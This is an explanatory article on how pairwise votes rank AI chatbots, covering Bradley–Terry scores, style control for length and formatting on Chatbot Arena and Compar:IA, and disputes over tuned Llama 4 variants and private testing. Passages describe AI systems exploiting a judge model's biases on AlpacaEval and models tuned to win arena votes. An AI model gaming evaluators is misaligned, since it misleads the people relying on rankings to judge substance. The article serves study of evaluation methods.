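# Separating presentation from substance in pairwise comparisons of AI answers

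## What a choice between two answers measures

In a pairwise comparison, someone sees two answers to the same prompt and chooses one or declares a tie. Researchers use these comparisons to rank AI models, and developers use them to train models. The method needs no answer key, so it works for requests such as help with wording a letter, where nobody has written down a correct response. But people respond to how an answer looks and reads as well as to its content, and the choice alone does not show how much each contributed.

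Suppose someone asks: "My recipe says to bake at 350 °F. What do I set my fan oven to, in Celsius?" One model replies: "About 160 °C. 350 °F is 177 °C, and a fan oven needs roughly 20 degrees less." Another model replies with a heading and numbered steps. It subtracts 32 from 350, multiplies the result by 5/9 to get 177, gives the oven setting in bold as 180 °C, and ends with a reminder to preheat. The arithmetic is correct, but the second reply leaves out the reduction for the fan, so the food will bake about 20 degrees too hot.

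The person votes for the long reply, perhaps because the layout made it look careful. She may not have known that fan ovens run hotter, and may have taken the visible arithmetic as a sign that the final number was right. Or she may have spotted the slip, corrected it in her head, and still preferred the reply that taught her the conversion. In each case, the vote records only that the long answer won. Most comparisons don't include voters' reasons, but a few platforms collect them. *DSArena* (2026), which has people compare data-analysis reports written by AI agents, gathers reasons along with votes.

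### Presentation and substance

Presentation is how an answer is delivered: its length, formatting, tone and wording. Substance is what an answer claims, explains or does, including whether it is correct and complete. In the oven example, the heading and bold type are presentation, and the missing fan adjustment is a flaw in substance.

Many features of an answer belong to both presentation and substance. Take a request to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is always even. A weak answer asserts that it is and gives 3 + 5 = 8 as an example. A better one writes the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, adds them, and gets 2(a + b + 1). That line makes the answer longer, but it is also the proof, so deleting it to make the two answers equally long would remove content too. *Does style matter?*, a post by LMSYS, the research group that launched the best-known public ranking of chatbots, acknowledges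 that its own method has this problem, since a step-by-step explanation can raise both the length and the quality of an answer to a reasoning question.

Tone and wording are also hard to separate from substance. "The bridge is probably safe" is more cautious in tone than "the bridge is safe", but it also makes a different claim. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well language models represent the past, requires answers to fit a particular social context, which is partly a matter of rhetoric. It says that "style is often part of substance" and describes the two as overlapping circles.

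Voters usually get no instruction to separate presentation from substance. *How It Works*, Arena's guide for visitors to its public ranking, tells them to decide which answer "best fits your needs". An answer can fit someone's needs by being easy to skim. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), a study of the French government's comparison site Compar:IA, describes such rankings as measures of human preference, not direct measures of factual accuracy or technical capability.

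### From votes to a ranking

An arena is a public website where users vote between answers from two anonymous models, and the operators turn the votes into a ranking. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure on the site that LMSYS opened in 2023 and a company now runs under the name Arena. A visitor types any prompt, reads the two answers side by side, and votes for one or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. The designers chose pairwise votes over marks out of ten because a crowd of strangers would not share one grading standard.

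Later evidence supports that choice. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million votes cast on the site between May 2023 and August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share was 17.1%. But the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, when most of the votes were cast. Voters became harder to please, but their relative preferences held steady. However, a win only means that one answer was judged better than the other, and both may be poor.

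To get from single votes to a ranking, arenas fit the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model one number, its strength. Writing $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ for the strengths of models A and B, the probability that A wins is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B)}}$$

The probability that A wins is 50% when the two strengths are equal, and it approaches 100% as A's lead in strength grows. Fitting the strengths means finding the values that make the observed votes most likely. This is a logistic regression with one column for each AI model and one row for each vote. Each row has +1 for one of the two models compared, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest. Only differences between strengths enter the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary.

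LMSYS at first used the Elo system from chess, which updates a player's rating after every game and gives recent games more weight. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that this suits chess players because their skill changes, whereas a model with fixed weights stays the same. The order of the votes on such a model should not matter, so Bradley–Terry can use the whole history at once. LMSYS counts a tie as half a win and half a loss.

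The published scores still look like chess ratings, because the arenas stretch and shift the strengths:

$$\text{Score} = 1000 + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\beta$$

On this scale, a model that leads by 400 points has win odds (the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing) of ten to one, which is about a 91% chance of winning. For a 100-point lead, the odds are 10 to the power 100/400, or about 1.78, so the model should win 1.78/2.78, or about 64%, of its votes against the other model. *GenAI Arena* (2024) gives the same figure for ratings of 1200 and 1100. A lead that looks large on a leaderboard can therefore leave the weaker model winning more than a third of the time. The 1000 is arbitrary, and some researchers centre their scores on 1500 instead. Arena calls the rescaling "a purely cosmetic transformation".

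Every estimated strength has a margin of error, so Chiang and colleagues set a model's rank at one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. Several models can share first place under this rule.

The formula defines strength as the tendency to win votes and has no term for correctness. If voters in the oven example keep choosing the long reply, the model that wrote it rises in the ranking.

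### What holding presentation constant estimates

The usual remedy is to add a term to the regression. Let $d$ be the measured difference in presentation between the two answers, for instance in length, and let $\gamma$ describe how strongly votes go with that difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma d)}}$$

Setting $d$ to zero gives an estimate of how A would do against B if their answers were equally long. Arenas that do this for length and formatting call it style control. The calculation is always the same, but the meaning of the result depends on why presentation is linked with votes. Suppose A usually writes longer answers than B and beats it 64% of the time, but the estimate at equal length is 50%.

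One possibility is that A's developer has trained it to pad its answers, and voters prefer the padded answers even though their content is no better than B's. In that case, 50% is the fair figure for substance, and the other 14 points come from length that adds nothing to quality. Statisticians call such a factor a confounder, which means it is correlated with the thing they are studying and separately affects the outcome, without being a result of that thing. LMSYS calls length a confounder and gives the example of a model that writes terse, accurate answers and a rival that is weaker on substance but writes long, "flowery" ones.

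Presentation may also be part of what a model does well. Suppose A spends its extra words on signposts and short explanations that help readers find and follow what they need. The better model then earns votes through its presentation, which makes presentation a mediator, a variable on the path from cause to effect. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, treat length as a mediator when they correct an automatic benchmark. Which model wrote the answer affects its length, and the length affects the verdict. Statisticians call the effect that remains with a mediator held fixed a controlled direct effect. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a new way of teaching maths that raises exam scores partly by making students more confident. The controlled direct effect is the gain in scores with confidence held at one level.

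That is a sensible quantity for a researcher who wants to know how the teaching works, but a school deciding whether to adopt it would want the whole gain, including the part that comes from confidence. Similarly, the 50% figure estimates how A would fare if it wrote at B's length, and the 64% figure shows which model people would rather have. Dubois and colleagues call length an "undesirable" mediator, which is a judgment about what the benchmark should reward and can't be derived from a regression.

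Holding a mediator fixed can also widen a lead. In a simulation by Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), described in *Not always towards the null*, more education raised the risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points overall. The increase was 13 points when they held smoking constant, because educated women smoked less and the adjustment removed that protection. Similarly, a chatbot with excellent content but dense, unbroken paragraphs would score higher once an analyst held layout constant, although its users would still have to read those paragraphs.

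Finally, length may not influence voters at all. They might reward complete proofs, which take more lines, without noticing how long the answers are. Smit and colleagues point out that adjusting for a consequence of a variable partly adjusts for the variable itself. An analyst who equalizes length here therefore also partly equalizes completeness, and A loses credit for steps it supplied. In that case, 50% would be too low as a measure of substance.

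Whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator also depends on the question. *The curse of dimensionality*, a study of childhood diarrhoea in western Kenya, describes the general case, in which one factor influences a second and both influence the outcome. Estimating the effect of the second factor requires adjusting for the first, but the second should not be adjusted for when estimating the effect of the first. Length is therefore a mediator if the question is how the choice of model affects votes, since the model produces it. If the question is how correctness affects votes, a habit of writing at length that happens to accompany correctness is a confounder. LMSYS and Dubois and colleagues use different words for length, but both fit a regression of the form above.

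All of these links probably operate at once, and each makes $\gamma$ positive. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that votes alone cannot settle how much of the association is bias and how much is quality, which is one reason researchers still dispute whether to remove the effect of presentation at all. Smit and colleagues note that in logistic regression, estimates in terms of odds can change when an analyst adds a variable that is neither a confounder nor a mediator. Bradley–Terry strengths are such estimates, so some of the change in scores after an adjustment can be a mathematical artefact.

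### Who is judging

The judge can be a website visitor, another person, or a language model. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) fits the same Bradley–Terry formula whether a human or a language model gives the verdict. The resulting scores look alike, but the preferences behind them can differ considerably.

Arena users are volunteers who write their own prompts and follow no marking scheme. They know what they wanted from an answer, but not always whether the answer is true. Chiang and colleagues found that their votes agreed well with those of expert raters. Paid raters follow instructions, usually on prompts someone else wrote, and a small group can supply a very large dataset. In figures compiled by Chiang and colleagues, 143 people account for the 338,704 conversations in a preference dataset from the AI developer Anthropic, an average of more than 2,300 each. Chatbot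 Arena's 243,329 conversations came from about 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. A single person's preference for bullet points could therefore noticeably affect the paid raters' data but not the arena's.

A judge model is a language model used in place of a person to choose between answers. It is cheap and fast, and it often picks the same winner as people do. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) checked its judge against three native speakers, one each for English, Korean and Chinese, on roughly 100 comparisons per language. When neither the judge nor the human called a tie, they agreed on the winner 88 to 93% of the time. This agreement is much better evidence that the judge picks the same winners as people than that it picks them for the same reasons. If the tidier answer is usually also the better one, a judge that goes by tidiness will agree with a careful reader on most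 pairs. It will disagree on the pairs where the tidier answer is worse, and those are the pairs needed to separate presentation from substance.

AlpacaEval, the benchmark that Dubois and colleagues set out to correct, originally didn't control for length and style because its designers had found that people had biases similar to the judge model's. Its use as a public leaderboard showed that AI systems could exploit the judge model's biases more than they could probably have exploited human ones.

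Reward models reflect readers' choices even less directly. Developers train them on preference data to give an answer a numerical score, and then train chatbots to earn high scores. Most reward models score each answer separately. A slight preference for long answers in the original votes may become stronger, weaker or different in form in the scores. Zilinskas and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that the pattern of preferences for features such as length depends on whether the evaluator is a person, a judge model or a reward model. A result about one kind of evaluator therefore needs to be tested on the others before it can be assumed to apply to them.

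### Ways of holding presentation constant

Researchers have tried four broad designs.

- Adjusting afterwards means collecting ordinary votes, measuring how the two answers differed in length and formatting, and estimating by regression how the votes would have gone without those differences.
- Matching beforehand means preparing two versions of one answer that are meant to differ in a single attribute, such as tone, and seeing which version the judge chooses.
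- Rewriting means having a language model rework existing answers, either to change one attribute or to bring both answers into a common style, and comparing the reworked texts.
- Using pairs with a known right answer means setting a correct answer against an incorrect one that may be longer or better formatted, so that a choice of the incorrect one counts as an error.

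## Chatbot Arena: adjusting votes for length and formatting

In the summer of 2024, parts of the Chatbot Arena ranking looked odd to people who used the models. GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's small, cheap model, shared sixth place with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although users' experience seemed to favour Claude. In an August post, LMSYS argued that length and formatting partly explained this mismatch, and introduced style control to estimate how much of it they explained.

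### How the adjustment works

Style control uses four measurements of each answer: its length in tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes) and its numbers of headers, bold phrases and list items. The formatting counts come from markdown, which formats plain text with symbols such as hash signs for headers and asterisks for bold. A short program can count all four, so nobody has to judge whether an answer is well laid out.

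For each measurement $f$, LMSYS takes the difference between answers A and B and divides it by their sum:

$$z = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}\right)$$

Dividing by the combined length makes the difference proportional. A 20-token gap gives 20/1,020, or about 0.02, for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 20/60, or about 0.33, for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. An answer twice as long as the other always gets about 0.33, and no answer can get more than 1.

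The formula suits length better than formatting. One header against none gives a fraction of 1, and so do ten against none, although an answer with ten headers would look very different from an answer with one. If neither answer has a header, the fraction is 0/0 and the analyst has to choose a value, most obviously zero.

The four values then enter the Bradley–Terry regression next to the models' strengths:

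$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

LMSYS calls the $\beta$s model coefficients and the $\gamma$s style coefficients, and fits them all together. In effect, length gets a strength of its own, just as each model does, and this is always added to the strength of the model that gave the longer answer.

Suppose two models split their votes evenly, but one usually writes much longer answers. The ordinary regression gives them equal strengths. If votes across the site tend to go to longer answers, style control attributes part of that model's success to length and ranks the model with shorter answers higher. With style control, the difference between two models' coefficients gives the expected result when their answers match on all four features.

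### How much length counts

LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, with formatting alone, and with length alone.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Each number is the change in the log odds of winning (the natural logarithm of the odds) for a one-unit increase in the feature. The size of a unit depends on what "normalize" means in the formula, and LMSYS doesn't define it. It usually means standardizing, which is subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the values are. LMSYS also says style coefficients need proper normalization before they can be compared, and standardizing would allow that.

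On that reading, each additional standard deviation of length advantage multiplies an answer's odds of winning by $e^{0.249}$, or about 1.28. Between two otherwise equal models, a one-standard-deviation advantage would raise the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. A rating lead of 0.249 × 400/ln 10, or about 43 points, would have the same effect. The post doesn't give the standard deviation, but if it were about a third, a one-standard-deviation advantage would mean that one answer was twice as long as the other.

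If "normalize" means leaving the fraction unchanged, length has a smaller effect. An answer twice as long as its rival would gain 0.249 × 0.33, or 0.083 in log odds, which is about 14 rating points. The 43-point figure assumes that "normalize" means standardize, which is the more natural reading.

The formatting coefficients are much smaller when the regression includes length. Again assuming standardization, an extra standard deviation of list items is worth about 5 points, headers about 4 and bold type about 3. Without length, the list coefficient is more than three times as large.

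Controlling for length shrinks the formatting coefficients because longer answers tend to contain more formatting. Suppose voters prefer longer answers and are indifferent to lists. Answers with lists will still win more often because they are usually longer, so an analyst who records only lists will conclude that voters like them. Once the analyst adds length, the list coefficient measures the effect of lists among answers of similar length, and most of the apparent preference disappears. In the LMSYS data, adding length cut the coefficient for lists by 72%, for bold type by 66% and for headers by 45%. Adding formatting cut the coefficient for length by only 7%.

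LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant style factor and that formatting effects were "second order". This is well supported as a description of which feature best predicts votes. But length could be a proxy for completeness, just as lists were a proxy for length, and completeness is harder to measure than length.

### What happened to the 2024 ranking

The adjustment changed the order considerably. The table shows some of the models that moved, and some that didn't.

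| Model | Unadjusted rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Grok-2-mini, the small version of xAI's chatbot, fell furthest, from sixth place to 18th. Under the arena's ranking rule, this means that five models were clearly ahead of it before the adjustment and 17 were afterward. But five models had shared sixth place, so scores in that part of the table were close, and a modest change in score could move a model many places.

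Claude 3 Opus gained most from the correction for formatting, even though length has by far the largest coefficient. The correction to a model's strength depends on the coefficient multiplied by how much that model's answers usually differ from its opponents', so a model that writes answers of ordinary length with very little formatting gains little from a correction for length and a lot from a correction for formatting. In the formatting-only regression, the formatting coefficients also include part of the effect of length, which probably explains why Opus slipped from 8th back to 10th when LMSYS controlled for both.

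The changes were similar on a subset of harder prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second into a tie for first, Claude 3 Opus climbed from 14th to 7th, and GPT-4o-mini dropped from 4th to 11th.

These changes brought the ranking closer to what users had expected. That is weak evidence that the adjusted ranking measures substance better, because LMSYS didn't compare either ranking with an independent test of the models' answers. Researchers working on the French arena Compar:IA later made such a comparison for a wider set of features.

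### Where the style coefficients come from

A model's strength is hard to separate from its style when the model always writes in the same style. Suppose that model A puts headers in every answer and model B never uses them. Every vote between them then compares an answer with headers to one without. If A wins 60% of the time, an analyst can't tell from those votes whether people like A's content or its headers.

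To see how the regression gets around this, split the difference in a feature into two parts. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the models' usual levels of the feature, and let $e$ be the amount by which this particular comparison departs from the usual difference. Then $z = s_A - s_B + e$, and the expression inside the regression becomes

$$\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z = (\beta_A + \gamma s_A) - (\beta_B + \gamma s_B) + \gamma e$$

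If the models never departed from their habits, $e$ would always be zero. An analyst could then raise $\gamma$, lower $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ to compensate, and fit the votes exactly as well as before. The information about $\gamma$ comes from the departures: votes in which A wrote more than it usually does relative to B, or less. (The fraction that LMSYS uses doesn't split up quite this neatly, but the main source of information is the same.)

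The regression therefore estimates how votes respond to presentation from a model's unusual answers, and the correction applies the same rate to its usual ones. A model may write an unusually short answer because it refuses the request, and lose the vote for that reason. It may write an unusually long one because it can solve the problem and shows the steps. In both cases, $\gamma$ is too large because it partly measures substance, and the correction then penalizes models that usually write long answers. A model may also ramble when it can't solve a problem, which would make $\gamma$ too small. LMSYS mentions that an analyst could add words associated with refusal as another feature, which would deal with the refusal problem.

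Chat models have formatting habits consistent enough that formatting alone can often identify which model wrote an answer. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models had written an answer: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3. They replaced all the ordinary text with "xxx" and left only the formatting, such as headers, bold type, lists and code blocks. The classifier still identified the right model 73.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Claude wrote many answers without bold type or headers, while the other models used them more often.

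So a large part of the difference in formatting between two answers depends on which models wrote them. The style coefficients can still be estimated, because the classifier was wrong in more than a quarter of cases, which shows that each model's formatting varies. With many votes, even occasional departures from a model's normal style can give a precise estimate. But that estimate is based on how voters respond to unusual answers, and it may not accurately describe how they respond to the model's normal style.

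Sun and colleagues also found many stylistic differences that the four measurements miss. Their classifier identified the model correctly 97.1% of the time from the full text, and 88.9% of the time after they removed the formatting and punctuation and shuffled the words. It could still do so because the models use different words. ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "overall", while Claude often used "according to". In a separate test with four smaller models, telling the models to write in plain text reduced accuracy from 96.3% to 91.4%. Voters may not care about most of these differences, but if they do, the 2024 version of style control leaves that effect in the score.

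In its post, LMSYS called the analysis "still observational" and warned that longer answers may simply be better. It also announced plans for randomized trials of the effects of length and formatting. In such a trial, the arena might instruct the same model to answer at length for randomly chosen visitors and briefly for the rest. Length would then no longer depend on whether the model knew the answer, although the longer answers would still tend to contain more information.

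The arena has apparently not published any such trial. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) still describes the trials as future work in the copy on the arena's current website. The one major extension of the method, in 2025, again used ordinary votes.

### Adding tone and emoji

By early 2025, newer models on the arena had become more cheerful. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an April 2025 post by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added the number of emoji and the tone of the answers to the regression. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted each chatbot's side of a conversation into one of five tones from "very negative" to "very positive", with instructions to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the subject matter.

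With length and formatting also in the regression, the coefficients for tone were 0.029 for very positive, 0.015 for positive, −0.026 for neutral, −0.043 for negative and −0.003 for very negative. The coefficient for emoji was −0.004. Length again had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238, compared with 0.029 for headers, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold type.

When Chen and colleagues left out length and formatting, the tone coefficients grew in magnitude, just as the formatting coefficients had when length was left out. The coefficient for very positive tone rose to 0.042, and the one for neutral tone fell to −0.046. Cheerful answers are evidently longer or more heavily formatted on average, so some of the apparent effect of cheerfulness is due to length and formatting.

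The raw win rates show much larger differences by tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But these rates aren't adjusted for anything else, so they also reflect differences between models, and the newer models wrote cheerfully. Very negative answers went against the general pattern, beating negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this comes from prompts such as "Roast me", where a harsh answer does what the user asked. For those prompts, at least, tone is part of the substance, so correcting for it takes away credit the answer deserved.

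Controlling for style, emoji and tone together lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised that of Claude 3.7. The post promised to bring sentiment control to every category of the leaderboard. But when the arena released 140,000 conversations that July, the style data it supplied with them consisted of token and markdown counts, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. (LMArena was the site's name at the time.)

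### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick became the best-known case of a model tuned for arena voters. Meta announced the Llama 4 models in April 2025, and Maverick immediately took second place on the arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The programmer Simon Willison at first thought this was the model Meta had released, but developers who downloaded Maverick got a different one. Willison pointed out in a correction to *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that Meta's announcement attributed the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version".

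AiNews reported that Meta had described the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality". With style control on, it fell from second place to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. It scored 1307 with style control and 1417 without, but the 110-point difference doesn't measure the effect of style, because only gaps between models on the same board are meaningful.

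The arena then added the version that Meta had released. It ranked 32nd, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. It was below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had all been out for some time.

The two versions were about 30 places apart, and controlling for length and formatting lowered the experimental one by three places. If those features had explained the whole difference, style control should have lowered it to roughly the released version's rank. Most of the gap therefore seems to have come from something other than the four measured features. The comparison is rough, because Tech Edition doesn't give the released version's rank with style control, and places near the top of the table may be further apart in points than places lower down.

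One possible explanation is presentation that the regression didn't measure, such as chattiness or enthusiasm. Chen and colleagues found small coefficients for their measures of tone, though, so tone alone probably isn't responsible. The regression may also have adjusted too little for length, because it used a general rate and votes may have tracked length more closely for this model, which its developer had tuned to please. Or the experimental version may have been better in substance at what arena visitors ask for, such as casual conversation. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing the content of the two versions' answers to the same prompts, not just their ranks.

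The arena published more than 2,000 votes involving the experimental model, along with the conversations. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, it complained that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customized for human preference, and promised to update its policies. Meta told TechCrunch that it experiments with many variants, and that this chat-optimized one "also performs well on LM Arena". Despite its harsh headline, heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the arena had no specific rule against customized versions and that Meta had labelled the model "Experimental".

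### Choosing among private variants

A few weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tried out many more versions. The researchers, from several universities and Cohere, a company that competes on the arena, counted the anonymous models in samples of the arena's comparisons collected between January and March 2025. They traced 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and another 16 on the arena for models that handle images. Google had 10 on the main arena, and academic laboratories had none.

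Private testing helps a developer partly through luck. Every score contains some random error, so a developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best score will tend to pick one whose error was favourable. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting the same image model to the arena twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two variants of a larger model, both of which had looked like good candidates for release, and these scored 1059 and 1097.

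LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap between their scores was statistical noise. That's correct, since each score had a margin of about 20 points, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who keeps only the best of several scores is exploiting that noise.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1200. In one passage they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. Those figures can't both describe the same simulation. LMArena replied that the result depended on how much the researchers had assumed the variants differed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking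 to zero as new votes came in.

Luck alone could plausibly produce LMArena's figure. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good models will, on average, score about 2.25 standard errors above its true level. A model with 4,400 votes on the arena in October 2026 had a margin of error of 9.4 points, or a standard error of 4.8, so its score would be inflated by about 11 points. With 3,000 votes, this estimate would be slightly higher.

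However, developers can select for more than luck. If the 27 variants differed in how warmly or how fully they answered, the winner would also tend to be the one whose manner voters liked most. New votes wouldn't remove that advantage, because people do prefer its answers. LMArena says that any sizeable gain has to come from "substantial model improvements" and that helping developers find their best model is a good thing. That is true if the best model is the one that people vote for. If the ranking is meant to reflect substance, it depends on why people vote for that model, and style control corrects only for length and formatting.

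Training on arena data may have similar effects. Singh and colleagues gave a model further training on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of arena data from none to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a judge model, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. The objection is fair, but the experiment still suggests that a model can get much better at arena-style prompts without improving much in general.

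LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, that it had published its policy in March 2024, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since the start of 2025. It added that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison found this disappointing, because a developer could still use the scores of dozens of variants to choose which to release, and leave the others unpublished.

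LMArena did change some rules. It said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until that model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy in force since April 2026, restricts the leaderboard to models that are generally available to the public. That rule addresses the mismatch between the two Mavericks, but a developer can still tune a model for arena voters as long as it releases that model.

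### The leaderboard in late 2026

Style control began as an optional view and is now the default. Cherry Studio's *Model Leaderboard* (2025) has a copy of the leaderboard from 12 June 2025 that still lists models by unadjusted rank, with the style-controlled rank in a second column. By October 2026, LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* page, which tracks the scores, labelled the style-controlled board the "default view". The arena probably switched between those dates.

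In the June 2025 copy, the adjustment still changed the ranks of some leading models. The top two kept their places. Among the models tied for third, an OpenAI model rose to second, a Google model fell to sixth, and an xAI model fell to eighth. The arena's July 2025 data release described the style coefficients as fairly stable over time, so the preference for longer answers had not faded.

Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control, and anyone can download the full history. Its public ranking package, *Arena-Rank*, includes an example that computes the style-controlled leaderboard. But the main page shows only one set of scores at a time, so visitors don't see how far the current leaders would move without the adjustment.

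The adjustment may change the order of the top models. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models and 9.2 million votes on its text leaderboard. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points, Gemini 4 Argon had 1520 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 1507. These are close to the style-controlled scores from October. The tenth model had 1501, only 26 points behind the leader, which would be expected to win about 54% of its votes against the tenth. If the 2024 length coefficient still holds, and its unit is one standard deviation, a model whose answers are typically half a standard deviation longer than its opponents' would lose about 22 points to the adjustment, more than the 19 points between second place and tenth.

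## Compar:IA: a wider adjustment checked against benchmarks

The French government opened its own arena, Compar:IA, in October 2024. The Ministry of Culture and DINUM, the state's digital directorate, run it to collect prompts and preferences in French, which are scarce in public datasets. Visitors vote as they do on Chatbot Arena and can chat for as long as they like before choosing. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, report more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, with about 89% of the data in French. Schools and universities use the site widely, and a national digital-skills platform has added it to its AI course.

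Compar:IA ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model and, like Arena, turns style control on by default. In September 2026, Simonas Zilinskas, who works for Compar:IA, and two co-authors at Université Paris Dauphine-PSL published a study of the effects of such an adjustment. They put many more features into the regression than LMSYS had, and compared the raw and adjusted rankings with capability tests that don't depend on votes.

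### The votes and the measurements

The study uses 137,293 French-language votes, leaving out ties. The rankings cover the 116 models with at least 100 votes. The site paired the models at random in 72% of cases, and the visitor chose them in 19%.

People can vote partway through a conversation, and 11.2% of these conversations continued after the vote. Counting the bold phrases in the finished conversation would therefore include text that the voter hadn't seen. The researchers rebuilt each model's side of the conversation as it stood at the moment of the vote, and removed any hidden reasoning stored with it. They then took 13 measurements:

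- Formatting: the numbers of bold phrases, headers, list items, code blocks and emoji.
- Length: the number of tokens.
- Language: three readability formulas, two measures of vocabulary variety, the average sentence length and the share of long sentences.

The regression uses the difference between the two answers on each measurement, in standard deviations. Unlike LMSYS, the researchers don't divide this difference by the sum of the two values, so a gap of ten headers counts ten times as much as a gap of one, but a gap of 100 tokens counts the same between short answers as between long ones. When they split the data by length, a standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers and only 6.3% among longer ones. Because the scaling differs, the coefficients can't be compared with those from Chatbot Arena.

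One person, or one class working through the same exercise, may have cast many of the votes. The public data contain no user identifiers, so the study's margins of error can't account for this.

### Measuring vocabulary variety

The simplest measure of vocabulary variety is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The dog chased the cat" has five words, four of them different, so its ratio is 0.80. "The dog chased the cat and the cat ran" has nine words, six of them different, so its ratio is 0.67. The ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer because words such as "the" recur.

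The moving-average type-token ratio, or MATTR, deals with this by looking at a fixed number of words at a time. With a window of four words, the shorter sentence has two windows. "The dog chased the" contains three different words out of four, and "dog chased the cat" contains four out of four, so the average is 0.875. The longer sentence has six windows, with 3, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 4 different words, and its average is also 0.875. For a text of $N$ words and a window of $n$ words, with $V_i$ different words in window $i$, the formula is

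$$\text{MATTR} = \frac{1}{N-n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-n+1}\frac{V_i}{n}$$

Zilinskas and colleagues used a window of 50 words. In the *MATTR User Manual*, Covington (2007) recommends windows of up to 100 words for detecting repetition, and larger ones for estimating the size of a writer's vocabulary. A high score in this study therefore mostly means that an answer doesn't repeat its words within a few sentences. In *Estimating Lexical Diversity Using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)*, Bestgen points out that the measure ignores repetition across distances longer than the window, so restating the introduction 500 words later doesn't lower an answer's score. Bestgen also notes that words near the beginning and end of a text count for less because they fall into fewer windows.

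### Why the estimate for bold type keeps shrinking

The table gives the change in win odds for a one-standard-deviation advantage in each feature. All estimates adjust for which model wrote each answer.

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
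| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| MATTR | – | – | +16.8% |

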